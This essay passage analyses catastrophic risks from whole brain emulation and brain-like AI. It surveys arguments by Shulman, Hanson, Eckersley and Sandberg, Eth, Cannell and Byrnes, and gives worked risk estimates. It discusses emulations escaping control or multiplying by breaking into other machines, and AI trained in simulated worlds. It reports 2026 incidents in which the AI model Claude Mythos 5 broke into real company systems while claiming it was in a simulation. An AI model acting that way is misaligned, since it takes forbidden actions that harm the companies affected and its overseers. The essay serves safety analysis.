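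The argument depends on plentiful computing power. At 20,000 chips each, a thousand altered copies running at once would need 20 million chips, half the memo's forecast of about 40 million worldwide by the end of 2026. Evolutionary search on human minds is therefore impractical at first, and would become a serious danger only when emulations were far cheaper to run. In the meantime, developers might try cruder changes, such as simulating the effects of a stimulant. Shulman expects most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few would make it more productive.

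At a workshop summarized in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, suggested that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. If so, developers could knowingly make an emulation less human without wanting it to be dangerous. For example, an emulated worker who never feels guilty or gets distracted by a friend's problems might get more done.

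### Competition between groups of copies

Values could also change without anybody altering a brain, because some emulations would make more money than others. In his argument about self-sacrificing groups, Shulman notes that people's productivity varies during the day. A company could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when it finished. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. It requires emulations that don't mind being deleted, such as those who think a person survives in their other copies.

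If a working emulation earns more than its computers cost, its owner will make more copies until wages fall to the cost of the computers. Even a modestly more productive group can then outbid everyone else for computing power, so emulations that insist on staying alive can't afford the computers they need. A country could ban the practice, but Shulman thinks a rival that allowed it might grow so much faster that the ban would not last.

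Such a group would also be frightening in a war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a group whose members expect to be deleted anyway might consider it acceptable, since it could replace them with new copies.

Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that the parts of one animal's brain share values more closely than a family or a species does, and that a team or a firm shares them more closely than a nation does. If one central emulation makes only brief copies, what they learn from their different jobs is lost, because there may be no way to merge them, but letting them keep what they learn makes their values diverge. He thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. An emulation could agree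 before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its computers, just as farmers have long had to live on what their land produced.

Hanson's reply is convincing against the claim that one group of copies would end up running the world, but it is less reassuring about war. A smaller group, the size of an army, could still behave as Shulman fears, and Hanson himself expects many copies of the same highly trained worker. His alternative also doesn't save emulations who want to live, since under his contracts they still end when the money runs out.

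Shulman also saw a benefit. Two hostile countries could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's laboratories, then reset the inspectors so that they could report a violation but not take home any secrets. If this worked, it might prevent some of the races that cause accidents.

### Malevolent volunteers and owners

Emulations can be made dangerous on purpose in an unusual way, because the person who wants the AI beyond control may also be the person it copies. A volunteer who plans from the start for his copy to escape everyone's control has helped to make a dangerous AI on purpose. If a decent volunteer's copy turns cruel after a year in power, that is an accident. A dictator with a million emulated policemen is a case of misuse, even if his rule is terrible, because the policemen still obey him.

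Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, think it would be crucial to screen the first people to be emulated for malevolent traits, because the first emulations could have great power over everything that followed. They note that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such traits, and that a similar dictator with access to uploading would not have to die. They also think malevolent people take more risks and ignore more warnings, so having one in charge of a project would make accidents more likely.

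Screening is hard because the most dangerous people are probably the least likely to have a diagnosis. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, many of whom are there because they are impulsive. Althaus and Baumann argue that someone callous and manipulative but patient is more dangerous than someone callous and impulsive. The patient person could get through the usual interviews and questionnaires undetected, so Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that people can't manipulate, perhaps based on brain activity. They suggest that interviews with former colleagues and partners would help in the meantime. They also warn that competition could bring malevolent traits back later, even if none of the first emulations had them.

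Wong (2024) argues the opposite in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation. He says with "almost a 100% certainty" that an emulation will not take over the world. He argues that a hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand calculus still don't understand it, and that people get bored and find it hard to stay angry for days, let alone centuries. He also argues that anyone who sped up their own mind to cause destruction would use so much electricity and acquire so much hardware that they would "light up like a beacon".

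The point about electricity is a good one for the early years. At 700 watts per chip, 20,000 chips use 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. But Wong makes an exception for people based in the few largest data centers, where a company or government would run its emulations. He expects constant monitoring there, though the owner might be the one doing it.

His argument about boredom is weaker. Someone could save a copy at its angriest and restart it every morning, so it never had time to calm down. A hundred copies could also divide up a library, with one learning calculus while another learned to break into computers.

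### Who approves of mind uploading

Several writers have worried that uploading would appeal especially to callous people. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested part of this idea with 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited online. The participants answered questions about their personalities and then read about a scientist who copies his brain onto a computer while his body dies. They rated how moral his decision was and whether he deserved punishment.

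The researchers had registered a prediction in advance that people with psychopathic traits would approve more. That link was weak and disappeared after minor changes to their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for one's own benefit, and found a more robust link. Its simple correlation with approval was only 0.18, compared with 0.15 for psychopathy, and accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers, though the researchers call the link strong. Squeamishness about sex was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.32. The result for Machiavellianism was also exploratory, so a new study needs to confirm it.

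Approval is weak evidence about who would volunteer. Participants judged what a fictional man, Henry, did to himself, and weren't asked to give up their own bodies. A selfish schemer might approve of Henry's choice but refuse to be scanned. A company would also choose among its volunteers instead of taking everyone who approved.

Still, a weak correlation can matter at the extremes. Suppose that willingness to volunteer has the same 0.18 correlation with Machiavellian traits, that both follow bell curves, and that volunteers come from the most willing 1% of people. About 3% of them would be in the top 1% for Machiavellianism, three times the usual share. A company could avoid this by inviting people at random, although most would presumably say no.

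### Stolen copies

A company can screen its volunteers perfectly and still lose control of a copy. An emulation is a very large file, and whoever has the file can run it. Shulman expects an enormous incentive for piracy, because a stolen emulation could do an employee's work, and labor would cost businesses far more than any software does today.

A thief could also control an emulation in ways that no kidnapper has been able to control a person. If the emulation refused to cooperate, the thief could restart it from the same point and try another lie or threat until one worked. Somebody cruel could make copies just to hurt them. Most of this is misuse, since the thief wants a worker or a victim and can switch the emulation off. The emulation becomes a dangerous AI if the thief removes its conscience and releases it, or if a desperate copy escapes and nobody can catch it.

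Early emulations would be hard to steal. Each would take up an estimated 3–5 petabytes of memory, according to the memo. Copying 4 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 37 days, and the thief would then need thousands of chips to run the emulation. A state could do this, and an insider might walk out with the disks, but an ordinary criminal would have to wait for much cheaper hardware.

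### Slow computers, many scans and open code

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow. The first emulations would then be few and slow, and people would have years to see what went wrong and make laws about it. If the final breakthrough came when computers were fast and plentiful, billions of quick minds could appear almost at once. Sandberg made a similar point about AI in general at the 2019 workshop. He preferred to meet the dangers early, and thought the worst case was a system that works well until it suddenly becomes dangerous and nobody can avoid it.

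They also thought, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understood them. If scanning comes last, the first person scanned may be the only emulation in the world for months. With many scans already made, many different people can start at the same time once somebody works out how to run them. As with the thousand engineers and philosophers, this helps only if the decent emulations could restrain the dangerous ones. Making many scans would also be expensive, since the memo estimates that scanning a single human brain with the cheaper current method would cost about $4 billion.

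Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is fairly safe if owners can keep others off their computers, and much more likely to destabilize world politics if computing power is easy to steal. With good security, an emulation that wants a thousand copies of itself has to buy or rent the hardware, which takes money and attracts attention, but with poor security it can break into other people's machines and multiply for free.

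Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depends on whether people can secure the computers. If they can, publishing the methods and software should make emulation safer, because outsiders could find copying errors that the developers had missed and no single group would get far ahead. If they can't, openness would give the same methods to people who could steal the computers needed to use them. In 2014, Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favored openness, because there were some arguments that computers could be made secure. The break-ins of 2026, when AI models got into real companies' systems during tests, are a reason to be less confident.

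Publishing the research therefore lowers the risk of an accident but raises the risk of deliberate harm. Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident and a 1% chance of causing one on purpose, or about 11% in total. Publishing everything halves the accidental risk to 5%. If computers are secure, the deliberate risk rises only to 2%, and the total falls to 7%. If they are insecure, the deliberate risk might rise to 20%, which would bring the total to 24%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who favors openness needs some view of how the real risks compare.

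Openness might not even reduce accidents if emulations took little enough compute to make evolutionary search practical. Every project would then have to agree to go slowly, which is much easier to arrange when there is one project than when there are a hundred.

### Emulation compared with other AI

An emulation could be dangerous in all these ways and still be safer than the alternative. Salamon argued in her talk that emulations would be relatively well understood, so people could prepare rules and safeguards before the technology arrived. She also thought they would give people more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety before anyone caught up. At five times human speed, they would have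 20 years.

This conflicts with the case for slow computers. Fast computers help if the leading project is careful and uses the time for safety, but they let a reckless one do more damage before anyone can react.

Salamon also mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Biological people fall behind as computers get faster, but emulations would speed up with the computers and could keep watching the AI programs they were experimenting with.

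80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, which adapts its arguments from Bostrom, adds that we would probably have some warning before a human brain is emulated. We should expect a convincing emulation of a worm well before one of a human, whereas other kinds of AI may improve less predictably. That looks right so far, since the worm emulation is still unfinished.

Some of emulation's other advantages look smaller than they once did. The 2026 memo argues that we have much better access to the internals of language models than we would have to those of an emulated brain, and that we have put far more effort into testing them. It also argues that even a perfect copy of a person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at the 2019 workshop, called emulation a terrible way to build a self-improving AI and preferred to engineer one. However,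 access to a model's internals did not stop Mythos 5 from breaking into a company.

A more basic objection is that emulations would not replace other AI. 80,000 Hours points out that a more capable kind would probably follow, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. (Brain research could also speed up other AI directly.)

Suppose that other AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it came first, and that emulation carries a 5% risk. Developing emulation first is safer only if it cuts the later risk from other AI below about 15.8%, because 5% plus 15.8% of the remaining 95% is 20%. That seems achievable if emulated researchers are at all good at safety work. But if emulation carries a 15% risk, it would have to cut the later risk below about 6%, which is much harder.

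If AGI arrives first, as most people expect, emulation can't help with that transition. Tallinn said that using emulations to keep up with AI would be like helping horses compete with cars. But emulation might not be very dangerous then either. An expensive mind that thinks a few times faster than we do would have trouble taking over a world where more capable AI was already on our side.

### A worked estimate

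The estimates below are for one company that emulates one person, tests the result and runs copies of it for ten years. They cover how likely the company is to end up with an emulation that would be dangerous if it became very powerful. Only the starting point is based on measurements, and only loosely. The rest are guesses, so the comparison between them matters more than the total.

*The person.* This estimate assumes that 1% of people would be dangerous with that much power, and triples that to 3% in case uploading disproportionately attracts dangerous people. It also assumes, as before, that a test catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. About one in 290 of those who pass, or 0.34%, would then be dangerous. The figure would be about 0.1% if volunteers were no more dangerous than anyone else, and 3% if the test were useless.

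*Copying error.* Say there is a 2% chance that the copy loses its empathy or judgment, stays intelligent and passes its tests.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company tries to make the emulation smarter within ten years, and a 20% chance that doing so ruins its values without anyone noticing in time. The risk from alteration is then 10%.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone steals a copy of the emulation and it becomes dangerous, because the thief either wanted that or lost control of it.

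If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.9966 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one is about 14%. The table shows how the total changes when one guess varies widely and the others stay the same.

| Source of danger | Guess | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.34% | 0.1% to 3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
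| Copying error | 2% | 0.2% to 10% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Alteration | 10% | 1% to 40% | 5.2% | 42.6% |
| Theft | 2% | 0.2% to 20% | 12.3% | 29.7% |

Most of the risk comes from altering emulations. The human base rate, the only input anyone has measured, hardly matters unless the screening fails, and even then it adds less than three percentage points. If the company kept a promise never to alter an emulation, the total risk would fall to about 4%, a far larger reduction than a better personality test would achieve.

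The estimate leaves out the possibility that power corrupts a decent person. Including that possibility, at the earlier guess of 10%, raises the total from 14% to 22% and makes corruption about as important as alteration. In both cases the danger comes from what happens to the emulation after the scan.

The chance of a catastrophe is lower than these figures, because people might stop the emulation. If they succeeded 19 times out of 20, which seems plausible for a mind that needs 20,000 chips, the 14% would fall to 0.7%.

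If we count every dangerous volunteer and half of the thefts as deliberate, the deliberate route accounts for about 9% of the 14% risk and the accidental route for the other 91%. Counting every dangerous volunteer this way errs toward a higher deliberate share. That share would rise to about a third if companies never altered their emulations, or if hardware became so cheap that the risk from theft rose to 20%.

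## AI that borrows from the brain without copying a person

An emulation begins with one person's whole character, including whatever kept that person decent. Developers of brain-based AI might instead copy the way a brain learns and leave out the drives that make most people care about each other, because an AI doesn't need those drives to write software or design a chip.

The 1% estimate for emulations may be far too low for AI that borrows from the brain without copying a person. Everyone psychologists have tested had a human brain, and nearly all grew up among other people. A simulation of a generic human brain would have human drives but no past for its developers to check. A learning program with goals invented by a programmer might lack human drives as well.

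Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers leave out concern for others or get it badly wrong, and that otherwise the AI turns out dangerous as often as a person would, which is 1% of the time. The chance of a dangerous AI is then 50% plus 1% of the remaining 50%, or 50.5%. The human rate contributes half a percentage point, and would matter much only if developers hardly ever made either mistake.

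This also changes the balance between accident and intent. In a hypothetical set of a thousand projects, suppose ten deliberately make a destructive or uncontrollable AI. If the human 1% applied to the other 990, about ten would make one by accident, and the two routes would be about equally common. At 50.5%, about 500 would do so, and accidents would make up 98% of the total.

### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's reply

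In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared emulation, brain-based AI, and AI that programmers design from scratch, and thought brain-based AI was the most dangerous. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains the reasoning. A designed AI is fairly orderly, so its makers have some hope of choosing its goals. An emulation is internally messy but already has compassion, whereas brain-based AI could be messy and also lack compassion.

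Eth accepts this and plots expected safety against similarity to the brain. The J-shaped curve dips as designs become more brain-like and harder to align, then climbs steeply once designs copy the brain closely enough to include human values.

Eth disagrees with Bostrom about which of the two safer kinds should come first. Bostrom seems to prefer designed AI, because starting with emulation would mean surviving two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth agrees that the arrival of designed AI would be the bigger risk, but wants fast-thinking emulated people to exist by then so they can handle it. One reason is that they could give a learning AI far more feedback about what people value. Eth also expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, since more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. That advantage might not last in the competitive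 economy Hanson describes, where companies would copy the most profitable workers and might treat safeguards as a luxury.

Bostrom worries that work on emulation would produce brain-based AI instead. For this reason, Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make brain-based AI more likely to come first.

The dip in the curve is convincing if developers copy only the parts of the brain that make an AI capable. It is less convincing if they study where compassion comes from, because an AI can resemble a brain in several ways. An AI with human social drives and otherwise ordinary software might be safer than one with a copied cortex and no social drives, even if it is less brain-like. Language models are also hard to place on the curve, because their design only loosely resembles a brain but they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

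If Bostrom and Eth are right that AI borrowing from the brain would be messy and hard to steer, accidents should make up a larger share of the danger, since that is a bigger problem for a company than for someone who wants destruction.

### Cannell's general learner

Jacob Cannell was more hopeful about brain-like AI. His *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argued that the brain has one powerful method of learning, along with some reward circuits and a small library of simple reflexes, rather than separate evolved modules for language, faces, social life and so on. In 2000, researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to see. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes, which they process mostly in brain areas that sighted people use for vision.

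If Cannell is right, what a mind learns matters much more than what it is born with. He wrote that the adult mind is 99.999% a cultural construct, though he later said he should have written "environmental". An AI with similar learning machinery and similar experience could therefore end up with a mind somewhat like ours by default, and developers could shape it by choosing what it experiences.

Several readers objected that brain areas do much the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognize faces. They also objected that a newborn horse can walk and run within hours, which leaves little time to learn. Cannell answered that areas end up with similar jobs partly because of where incoming nerves connect, and that the brainstem does contain ready-made circuits for movement. Another reader thought the evidence refuted only the most extreme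 version of the modular view, and pointed out that altruism, deception and sexuality still look evolved.

The point about altruism matters most for safety. The ferret experiment shows how a brain can acquire an ability but not where concern for other people comes from. Cannell's theory treats the basic reward circuits as innate, so somebody could copy the general learner perfectly and still not know what to reward it for.

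### Paperclips, curiosity and control

One reader used Cannell's theory to argue that a paperclip maximizer would not really be intelligent. An AI that can hold a conversation has to understand the claim that it would be good to stop making paperclips. If the claim came from someone whose previous 100 billion statements had almost all proved reliable, the AI would presumably believe it and stop. The reader admitted the argument wasn't conclusive, because the AI could reply that nothing is good except paperclips.

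Cannell thought developers could probably make a learner that multiplied paperclips, since evolution had produced humans who roughly follow the goal "be fruitful and multiply". But it would take a lot of work, because nobody can type a goal into such a system. Its developers would have to give it a crude starting reward and then train it in just the right way, so that it learns what a paperclip is and comes to value paperclips. When someone asked how likely developers were to do this while aiming for something else, he answered "Pretty unlikely".

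That is a good argument against one kind of accident, but Cannell thought the real danger came from goals that are much easier to specify, such as maximizing knowledge or the agent's own future freedom of action. He expected either goal to produce very dangerous agents. He compared the likely result to the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, which he thought was more like a sociopath than a paperclip maximizer.

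He also conceded that researchers had some idea of how to program curiosity and a desire for control, but that he knew of no realistic proposal for programming altruism. Even an AI with some altruism could go wrong if its altruism later weakened, or if it cared only about its creator and the creator died.

Cannell's concession takes away most of the reassurance. Curiosity helps an AI learn and a drive for control helps it get things done, so ordinary developers have good reasons to include both. Altruism is harder to build and improves the product less. Someone who wanted an uncontrollable AI could use the same simple drives, but there are far more ordinary developers, so the concession is mostly a reason to expect more accidents.

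Another reader replied that most AIs don't need altruism. We want a self-driving car to go where we tell it, and we probably don't want any AI to inherit human ambition or tribal loyalty. Cannell agreed about specialized machines, but thought the general agents managing them would need to care about people. Companies could avoid the problem by never building such agents, though competition makes that unlikely. Trading programs, for example, already act too quickly for a person to approve each decision.

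### Raising an AI in a simulated world

Cannell wanted developers to test brain-like AIs in virtual worlds before letting them into the real one. The first worlds would have no computers, so that an AI would have little idea what a simulation was. Designs that behaved well would move on to worlds with more technology, and eventually to reality. Software would record the AI's thoughts in a searchable log.

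When readers asked how he would stop the AI from working out that it was in a simulation, Cannell said that suspicion alone was not a problem. He gave the example of the ancient Gnostics, who suspected something similar about our world but knew nothing about computers and had no idea how to get out. Another reader worried that a human-style upbringing could fail spectacularly if an AI's intelligence grew much faster than a child's.

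Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, called simulated testing an excellent idea and wanted people to start preparing for it immediately. But he thought it should be an extra check on a design that developers already had good reasons to trust. Leaving computers out of the simulated world makes it harder for the AI to escape, but also makes the test less like the world the AI will operate in. The same training could produce a well-behaved AI in the simulation and a dangerous one outside it.

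Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned as people born two thousand years earlier, so a good method should survive such a change. This may be true of people, but people in both periods had the same innate drives, and none could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than their neighbors. The comparison therefore assumes that developers have already given the AI drives as sturdy as ours. The opposite problem is that an AI that had spent its whole life in simulations might easily mistake the real world for a simulation. In the incidents of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake, attacking real systems while writing that everything was a simulation.

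If the tests worked, they would greatly reduce accidents. Suppose that good training and simulated testing cut the failure rate among the 990 well-meaning projects to one in a thousand. We would then expect about one accident and ten deliberate cases, so accidents would fall to 9% of the total. The people behind the other ten projects could skip the tests, or use the same control over training to raise an AI in a simulated world that rewards cruelty.

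### Byrnes and the missing instincts

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that the cortex and several other large parts of the brain are general learners. But he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small parts that evolved for particular jobs, and that these parts calculate the reward. They make pain unpleasant and sweet food pleasant, for example, and he thinks some of them make us care about other people.

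A programmer who builds a brain-like learner has to replace those parts with a *reward function*, a rule that scores whatever happens to the AI. According to Byrnes, the same learning method could produce minds that want wildly different things, depending on the reward function. Instrumental convergence might make them behave alike for a while. He expects people, by default, to write reward functions unlike those of any human or animal.

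Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues more bluntly that a brain-like artificial superintelligence (ASI) that learns from rewards would be a ruthless sociopath unless somebody found a way to prevent it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines researchers who have a powerful brain-like AGI and can easily make it much more powerful, a possibility he had discussed in his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*. So far, their AI pursues its reward with "callous indifference to human welfare", and he tries to work out what reward function they should write instead.

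According to a forum summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes thinks power-seeking becomes likely once a reward-trained AI is capable enough and cares about outcomes, though he doesn't think every brain-like AI must seek power. Once an AI reaches that point, developers can't safely find its faults by trial and error. The new version makes reward function design a research priority, alongside working out how human social instincts operate.

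If Byrnes is right, the rate of psychopathy among people is a poor guide to how often AI would be ruthless. Psychopathy is uncommon because most people have social instincts. An AI that was never given them would turn out ruthless with hardly any special effort, whether or not its makers wanted that. By his test, nearly all the resulting catastrophes would be accidents, because the people who turned the AI on would not have wanted them. Suppose only one in ten of the 990 well-meaning projects gets the social drives right. The other 891 would end in accidents, outnumbering the deliberate cases by 89 to one.

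If someone discovered and published a reward function that reliably produced kindness, the overall danger would shrink and deliberate cases would make up a larger share of it, as with other safety methods.

An obvious objection is that today's most capable AIs are mostly friendly. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had been surprised by how capable the programming agent Claude Code had become while still accepting correction. But Byrnes's argument is mainly about a different kind of AI, which he expects to come next and to work more like a brain. Language models get much of their behavior by imitating human writing, whereas the AI he fears would learn mostly from rewards. In July 2026 Byrnes published a set of answers to common questions with the title *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.)

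One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked whether imitating people as they carry out long tasks could replace the social instincts in an AI. This seems to be the best hope for avoiding Byrnes's conclusion. Imitation has already given language models a working knowledge of human norms, without anyone identifying the instincts behind them. But a developer who then rewards the AI mainly for results might gradually train the decency out of it. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for systems that learn almost everything from rewards, and much weaker if companies reach AGI with something close to today's language models.

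### Where Byrnes and Cannell differ

Byrnes and Cannell reach different conclusions, but both expect AGI to use brain-like methods of learning, and both want to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into software. Cannell said in his replies to Byrnes that human altruism probably depends on innate social instincts, so neither of them thinks intelligence alone would make a brain-like AI kind.

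| Question | Cannell | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Do people have an innate drive for status? | No, children learn early that status is useful | Yes |
| How much does existing neuroscience tell us about social instincts? | About as much as it told the people who developed deep learning | Very little of what we need |
| What should the AI want? | Mainly to increase people's future options | Probably human flourishing itself |
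| What are simulated tests for? | Improving designs, mostly by tinkering | Checking designs that already have a good theory behind them |
| When will AGI arrive? (2022 estimates) | 75% chance by 2032 | Perhaps 10 to 40 years |

The disagreement about status affects how worried we should be, though both theories predict that an AI would develop ambition more easily than kindness. If Cannell is right, an AI with one simple drive could learn to seek influence over people as a child does. If Byrnes is right, the human desire for status needs its own machinery, but an AI without it would still find influence useful for getting other things.

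They also largely agree on how evolution could attach feelings to things that a brain has to learn about. The brainstem seems to have a crude detector for three dark blobs in a triangle, which responds to faces. As a baby's cortex develops a concept of a person, that concept becomes active at the same times as the crude detector. The older circuits can then use this correlation to connect the concept to the right emotions. Cannell calls this "correlation-guided proxy matching". An AI developer could try the same method, but would first need crude detectors for things like another person's distress.

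Byrnes expects human social instincts to involve perhaps 30 separate reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects about five. Suppose an AI needs all of them, and developers have a 98% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is then 90% with five reactions, but 55% with 30. So two people with nearly the same plan can expect very different numbers of accidents, although the 98% figure is invented and some of the reactions may not be essential.

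Cannell's preferred goal is also close to one he had warned about. In 2015 he listed maximizing future freedom of action as a simple and dangerous goal. By 2022 he wanted an AI to maximize *humanity's* future options, because options are useful whatever people turn out to value. Byrnes objected that an AI that always wanted people to have more options later would never want them to use any. It might also alter people to care about power instead of friendship. Cannell suggested having the AI maximize people's options as of a fixed date, such as 2048, and not care what they did with them afterward. Byrnes accepted that this would solve that particular problem.

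But the AI would still have to understand whose options count. Cannell himself said the real question is whether the AI is increasing its own power or ours. If the developers got that wrong, they would have accidentally built the dangerous agent he described in 2015.

### What emulation research could give to other AI

People who don't want brain-based AI might still help to create it. One critic of emulation research argues that scientists will learn to reproduce useful parts of a brain long before they can copy a person, and that AI companies will use whatever works. In the critic's view, solving nearly every problem in emulation would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. The critic also argues that most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

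The critic also expects partial copies to become less human as they become more useful. When scientists can't measure how some part of a brain works, they can train software to replace that part, as several makers of virtual flies have done. Training the software to be useful is easier than making it work the way the original part does. The result might match a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its own way of learning took over.

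Gwern's *WBE and DRL* ("whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning") describes a way to use brain data without copying anyone. Researchers show the same pictures to many people, record their brain activity, and train an artificial network to produce similar patterns when it sees those pictures. The aim is to capture what the brains have in common, so no single person matters much. Simpler versions already exist. For example, a network can learn from eye-tracking data which parts of a road a driver looks at, so it doesn't have to discover from scratch what is important.

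Gwern thinks this could produce AGI long before anyone emulates a person, because it doesn't require scanning and running a whole brain. He also admits that the early results were not necessarily the best on any task, and that using more ordinary data usually works better, as it has for language models, which became very capable mostly by learning from text. The critic likewise concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and blames the slow progress of neuroscience. But Byrnes notes that some of the basic ideas of deep learning, such as networks with adjustable connections, originally came from the study of brains, so there is a precedent for neuroscience contributing a great deal to AI.

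Brain data might also make AI kinder. Gwern suggests using brain recordings to teach an AI about things people find hard to put into words, including moral judgments and feelings of safety or fairness. If this worked, it could supply some of the concern for others that Byrnes expects to be missing. A company interested only in performance might not bother to collect these recordings.

Supporters of emulation partly answer the spillover argument by proposing to work on scanning rather than models of neurons. One supporter reasoned that better models of neurons would help people build brain-based AI, whereas a detailed scan is not much use without such a model. Emulation needs both, so better scanning should help emulation more than it helps other AI. A commenter replied that developers could use the scans as training data, much as Gwern describes, and asked what else they would do with such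 expensive data during the decades before the first emulation. The supporter admitted that he hadn't considered this.

Eth makes a similar case for tiny probes that could record activity inside a living brain. He thinks emulation probably can't succeed without them, but brain-based AI might, because it doesn't have to match every detail of a particular brain. The probes would speed up both. If brain-based AI were on course to arrive three years before emulation, and the probes sped up emulation by five years more than brain-based AI, emulation would come first. But if designed AI is 15 years ahead of both, which looks closer to the situation in 2026, it would still come first even with the probes.

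Wiring diagrams might help with safety. Byrnes would like a detailed map of the human superior colliculus, a small part of the brainstem that he thinks helps to calculate some of our innate preferences. Maps of such areas could show how evolution built our drives, while maps of the cortex would be more useful to someone who only wanted to build a better learner. Whether scanning makes accidents more or less likely may therefore depend on which part of the brain people scan first.

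As with other powerful AI, companies will probably be the first to use any methods that spill over. The spillover would therefore mostly raise the risk of accidents until someone published a capable brain-based system.
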